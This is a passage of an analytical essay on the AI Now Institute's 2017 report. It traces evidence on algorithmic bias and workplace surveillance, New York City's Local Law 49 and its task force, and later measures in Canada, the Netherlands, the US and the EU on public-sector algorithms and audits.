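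That reply is convincing for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves. The effect should be weaker for burglary or car theft, because victims report these wherever they live. The study was also a simulation, as Campolo and colleagues make clear, and The Markup (2021) notes that it used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The Markup analyzed 5.9 million of those predictions from 38 jurisdictions and found that the program tended to predict more crime where fewer white people lived. PredPol said it used no data on race, but in a segregated city, location carries much of the same information.

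### Word associations

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017) looked for bias in ordinary text. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, or vector. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Their test measures how much closer a word is to one set of words than to another:

association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

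Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts that the researchers tested embeddings trained on 840 billion words. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. Psychologists find the same pattern when they time how quickly people pair such words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the comparison with longer word lists and found the same difference, but no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

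Caliskan and colleagues also found that the embeddings linked occupations more strongly to women when women held a larger share of those jobs in the US, with a correlation of about 0.9. These associations were statistically accurate, but an employer who used the embeddings to rank applicants could favor men for jobs that men already held. The study measured associations in the embeddings and did not examine hiring decisions.

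Other researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes by adjusting the vectors. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes one such method, which aimed to keep the other relationships between words intact. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg then showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that stereotyped words still clustered together after the adjustment, so a system could recover much of the bias. AI Now had anticipated this kind of failure in recommendation 6.

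### Later evidence on bias and datasets

Large language models have since replaced these embeddings in many hiring tools, and researchers still find bias in the models. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, but gave black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

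By contrast, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) found that models that seemed fair in simple tests became biased when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably work, but editing the models' internal representations of race and gender usually reduced the gap to below 1 percent.

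Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and the conflicting results for black men suggest that one model's score on one test does little to predict the next. The internal edit counts against a sweeping version of recommendation 6, because it is a technical method that fixed the problem its inventors measured. It did not settle whether equal interview rates were the right goal.

Recommendation 5, on tracking datasets, has had more practical success. *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018 by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, including Crawford, proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why and how its makers collected it and what it is suitable for. Many public datasets now have a document of this kind. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training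 content, and a California law has required similar summaries for generative AI since January 2026.

These summaries contain much less than the life-cycle record the AI Now Institute wanted. They describe sources in general terms and do not let an outsider follow a dataset from one system to the next. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic survey of leading developers, found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

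### Control of workers and loss of jobs

In the report's chapter on labor, the AI Now Institute also objected that evidence was being neglected. Public debate was mostly about whether machines would take people's jobs, but the institute thought it "just as important" to study how software was already managing workers.

Campolo and colleagues take job losses seriously. They cite the McKinsey Global Institute's estimate that in 60 percent of occupations, about a third of activities could be automated. In their summary, they restate this as a claim about "the majority of workers", which is different because some occupations employ far more people than others. They also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that robots had cost the United States between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs from 1990 to 2007. Those were industrial robots, not AI software, and economists at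 the Economic Policy Institute objected that the media had distorted the findings. Campolo and colleagues caution that trials of a universal basic income, one proposed remedy, cannot show what paying everyone would do because they pay a limited number of people.

Uber is the main example of control. According to research by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the destination, so they could not avoid short, unprofitable trips. Uber also wanted drivers on the road at quiet times, when they earned less. Many new drivers set an income target and stopped working once they reached it, but they soon learned to work when demand was high. Uber responded with messages telling drivers they were close to a target, timed to keep them working when it suited the company.

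Office and shop workers faced other systems:

- Veriato's software recorded browsing, email and chat, took periodic screenshots, and used machine learning to flag unusual behavior. It could also score messages for negative language, which the company treated as a sign of low productivity or of plans to leave.
- Workday gave each employee a risk score based on 60 factors.
- Scheduling software predicted how busy a store would be, so that retailers could keep staff on call instead of giving them fixed shifts. Workers could not predict their income or plan child care. Oregon's legislature had just passed a bill requiring large employers in some industries to give at least seven days' notice.

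Campolo and colleagues acknowledge that employers watched and timed workers long before AI. But they argue that a company that records everything a worker does can use the data to learn what influences that particular person, without relying on general theories of motivation. The AI Now 2017 Report suggests that workers and unions should help design such systems and have a say in whether and how employers monitor workers.

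The argument is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. A 15-second limit is a simple rule that needs no AI. Much of the rest comes from journalism and from companies' descriptions of their own products, which may exaggerate what the software can do. None of it shows how many employers used these tools or how much pay workers lost, so the report had good reason to ask for more research.

### Work since 2017

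*Mobley v. Workday* is now a major test of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. That order did not decide whether the tools discriminate, but the case has already weakened a defense vendors might use, that only the employer makes the decision.

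Europe has gone further in regulating management by software. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, so it would not protect an ordinary office worker from software like Veriato's. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. The directive also bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

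Job losses in office work have become a more pressing question than the robot studies suggested. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) found no clear disruption in the US labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible, because a fall in hiring at the start of a few careers can be severe for the people affected and barely show in national totals. Both studies cover the period up to 2025, before the most capable AI agents were available.

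## How the report was received and what governments did

Recommendation 1 got most of the early attention. In an extract posted on the AI Now Institute's site, Wired reported the call to give up black boxes and added that government systems would probably become more complex as machine learning spread beyond technology companies. Nextgov likened unexplained algorithms to the taxes that American colonists refused to pay, and used Facebook's face tagging to show how little anyone understands deep learning. But as far as outsiders know, neither of the two government cases in the article, COMPAS and the Houston teachers' scores, used deep learning.

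Sample (2017), in the Guardian article *Computer Says No*, wrote that AI Now had urged agencies to "ban" black-box AI because nobody could explain its decisions. This left out part of the recommendation, in which AI Now also objected to systems that nobody had reviewed. An official who knew only the Guardian's version might have stopped using a neural network but continued to use a secret formula that nobody had reviewed.

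A committee of the British House of Commons was investigating the same problem. Its 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, concluded that accountability depends on transparency, and acknowledged a debate about whether people should see a system's workings or receive an explanation. The committee wanted the government to publish a list of the algorithms with significant effects in central government, a much milder demand than AI Now's. One witness, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, pointed to a bill before New York's city council as an example, not to the AI Now report.

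Scholars took up AI Now's next proposal, the algorithmic impact assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* cites the proposal as one source of an idea that was "gaining momentum" with governments and companies.

### From a ban to a procedure

An algorithmic impact assessment is a public account of a system's purpose, testing and likely effects, which an agency makes before adopting the system. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, set out the procedure six months after the 2017 report. Crawford and Whittaker were among the four authors. They restated recommendation 1 as a call to end the use of "unaudited" black boxes, which favors reading it as a condition of use. An agency would meet that condition in six steps:

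1. It publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". A school district's definition might cover any statistical model that evaluates teachers, which would include Houston's EVAAS, but it should not cover a spell-checker.
2. It lists the systems it has or wants, with their purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with any problems.
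4. It plans how outside researchers will get access once the system is running.
5. It invites public comments before making a final decision.
6. It gives people a way to challenge it. If the agency has hidden a system, accepted an overbroad claim of trade secrecy or done a poor assessment, they can go to an oversight body or a court.

The agency would then renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

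The best part of this design is that it applies before an agency signs a contract. The agency can then insist that the vendor give up secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects, and can choose another vendor if the first refuses. Houston's school district had much less bargaining power once its teachers' ratings depended on SAS. The procedure also covers systems that an agency gets for free. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given the New Orleans police its software, which made the city council less likely to notice it. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

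Reisman and colleagues modeled the procedure on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies must prepare. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the law requiring these statements forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency may describe a harm in full and then go ahead. Reisman and colleagues worried that their assessments could also become a formality, and they wanted a challenge to be able to stop a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". Because they offered no test for such a failure, a judge would still have to decide what to do about a risk assessment tool that satisfied one measure of fairness and violated another.

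### New York City's bill loses its disclosure rules

On August 24, 2017, before the report came out, New York City council member James Vacca introduced a bill on algorithms that agencies used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would have required agencies to publish the source code and let members of the public test the systems. The AI Now Institute cited the bill in its October announcement as a sign that others were moving in the same direction.

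*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) gives the fullest history of what followed. Rashida Richardson, who edited it for AI Now, had testified on the bill and joined the campaign around it, so this is a participant's account. At a hearing two days before AI Now's report appeared, city officials questioned whether the bill was feasible. They also feared that publishing code would expose the city's systems to attack and help people "game" them. A later draft required only a public list of systems and a plan for releasing technical information. On December 7, an amendment removed all the disclosure requirements and left a task force to study the subject. The council passed this version 47–0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

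The law required the task force to recommend how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could detect and correct unequal effects, and what the city should publish. It did not require agencies to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information, according to the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019).

### The task force

Whittaker and Solon Barocas, one of the editors of the 2017 report, sat on the task force, which gave AI Now a direct role in the city's deliberations. Members from outside government repeatedly asked which systems the city used. In April 2019, nearly a year after the task force formed, one of its chairs, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the council that the city did not plan to produce a list for the members or the public. The chairs also admitted that the group had not yet examined any system in use in New York.

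AI Now responded by publishing its own list, compiled from news stories and public documents. In comments to the task force, the AI Now Institute (2019) argued that many systems were black boxes even to the officials who used them. It added that vendors often claimed secrecy without evidence that an inspection would help their competitors.

The members also spent months on the definition of an automated decision system. Local Law 49 covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make or assist decisions, which could include adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad to avoid leaving out any important system. Others thought agencies could not manage so many systems. They never agreed on an alternative.

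Writing a definition was the first step Reisman and colleagues proposed, and New York's experience suggests that it is harder than they expected. New York was not quite a fair trial of their idea, though, because they wanted each agency to write a definition for its own work, while the task force looked for one that would suit the whole city, mostly without examples.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force had reviewed four systems by the time it reported in November 2019, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. It recommended a central body to advise agencies, starting with the systems that mattered most. Agencies would publish information where the law allowed and check internally for unequal effects, and could choose to bring in outside experts. Some members wanted the central body to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the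 recommendations left them out. The recommendations also did not require agencies to stop using systems that failed a check.

De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer on the day the city's report came out. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson dismissed the post as an attempt by the city to "seem like they did something". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist on the task force, was more hopeful. AI Now published a shadow report two weeks after the city's, but its contributors had written it in advance and did not review the city's recommendations.

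### New York's rules since then

The city eventually restored some of the disclosure that the council had removed in 2017. A week after the task force reported, council member Peter Koo introduced the bill that became Local Law 35 of 2022. Each year, agencies must report the algorithmic tools they use, including their purpose, the kind of data involved and any vendor, and the city publishes the results. The law does not require outside testing or make agencies stop using tools that work badly.

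New York is stricter with employers. Local Law 144 requires them to get an independent bias audit before using automated hiring tools. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation.

New York City's oversight of its own AI systems remains incomplete. In August, McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, had found that the city had only partially carried out 2023 recommendations on how government should use AI. In October, the privacy group EPIC (2026) testified at a city council hearing on a new series of AI bills.

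### Four later measures

Canada, the Netherlands, the United States and the European Union have each acted on part of what AI Now asked for. The table compares their requirements.

| Measure | What becomes public | Who tests | Must use stop after a failure? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Impact assessments, and summaries of expert reviews for riskier systems | The department, with expert review of riskier systems | Not automatically | Excludes national security systems |
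| Dutch SyRI ruling (2020) | Nothing new about the risk model | Nobody outside government could | Yes, the court removed the system's legal basis | Applies only to the SyRI legislation |
| US memo M-25-21 (2025) | A yearly list of AI uses, and summaries of waivers | The agency | Yes, unless a senior official grants a waiver | Excludes national security systems and some pilots |
| EU AI Act (2024) | A database entry for most high-risk uses by public bodies | Usually the developer | Yes, if the agency has reason to think the system is dangerous | Keeps police and migration entries out of public view |

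Canada's directive is the closest to AI Now's framework. Before launching a system that makes or supports decisions about people, a federal department must answer a long questionnaire about the system's risks and the precautions taken. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels. A human must make the final decision if the system scores above 50 percent, which puts it in level III or IV. Strong precautions reduce the score by 15 percent, so a system that starts at 55 percent can fall to about 47 percent and qualify for full automation. This rewards departments for being careful, but because they fill in the questionnaire themselves, it also gives them a reason to overstate their precautions. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the tool as "checklist-style". The directive does not include the process Reisman and colleagues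 wanted for challenging an assessment.

The Dutch case went furthest toward a ban. SyRI combined personal data from many public bodies, including tax and benefit records, to flag people for possible fraud. The government kept its risk model secret, partly because it feared, as New York's officials had, that people would change their behavior to avoid detection. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and they did not need to find that SyRI was inaccurate. As in Houston, it was enough that outsiders could not verify the results. Neither the judges nor the people affected could check how the system worked, and many of those people never learned that it had processed their data.

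The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

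An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data may test the system by sending it queries and studying the outputs. A system can therefore pass while its code and data stay secret, which may be reasonable if the tests are good. But the agency does not have to publish its impact assessments, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it tested well or complied at all.

The EU AI Act treats many uses of AI in policing, welfare, education, migration and the courts as high-risk. A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system and must register the use. The developer usually certifies its own product, and outside checks are mainly for some biometric systems. If a public body has reason to think a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and inform the developer and the regulator. The regulator can order the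 system off the market.

Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including one on predicting solely from profiling that a person will commit a crime.

Both the American memo and the EU Act leave out software that only follows rules written by people. Welfare software with a secret income threshold could therefore fall outside both. AI Now's recommendation covered "algorithmic systems" of every kind, as Canada's directive does.

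### How much came from AI Now

AI Now's influence is easiest to trace through people. Whittaker and Barocas are examples in New York, and Richardson joined the White House science office in 2021. The following year, the office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for testing, notice and a human alternative to automated decisions. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the budget office to draw on the blueprint when writing its rules for agencies. M-25-21 replaced those rules under President Trump but kept many of the same practices. These links connect AI Now to the federal rules, but many other people and organizations contributed to the blueprint, and nothing in this history shows that any particular rule came from recommendation 1.

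Canada may well have borrowed from AI Now, since its assessment has the same name as AI Now's and came a year later, but the shared name does not prove this, and the scoring system is Canada's own. The Dutch ruling came from a lawsuit by civil rights groups and a trade union under European human rights law. The EU Act follows the EU's older rules on product safety and data protection. The ruling and the Act are better explained as separate responses to the same problem.

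### AI Now turns against relying on audits

By 2023, AI Now had become much more skeptical of the remedy it had recommended. In *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that audits can strengthen the companies they examine. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, can influence the standards, and can sell auditing tools to everyone else. Technical audits also tend to test whether a product works equally well for different groups, not whether anyone should use it. A company that passes can present the result as approval. Kak and West wanted companies to be required to show that their products were not harmful, and wanted firm legal limits on some uses.

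*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) developed this idea, returning to the comparison with drugs in the institute's 2017 announcement. It focused less on companies' own trials than on the US Food and Drug Administration's power to keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective.

New York's hiring law offers some support for this skepticism. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

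The best evidence for audits comes from outside researchers. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for identifying gender from photographs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 percent to under 2 percent, and IBM's from about 35 percent to 17 percent. Amazon, which the first audit had not examined, had an error rate of 31 percent. Public exposure had apparently pushed the named companies to improve, although they might have done so anyway.

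Raji and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Outsider Oversight* that auditors need legal access to systems, protection from retaliation and an oversight body of their own. These measures would address the complaint that companies control their own examinations, but not Kak and West's other objection, because a police department cannot determine from a 2 percent error rate whether it should be analyzing faces at all.
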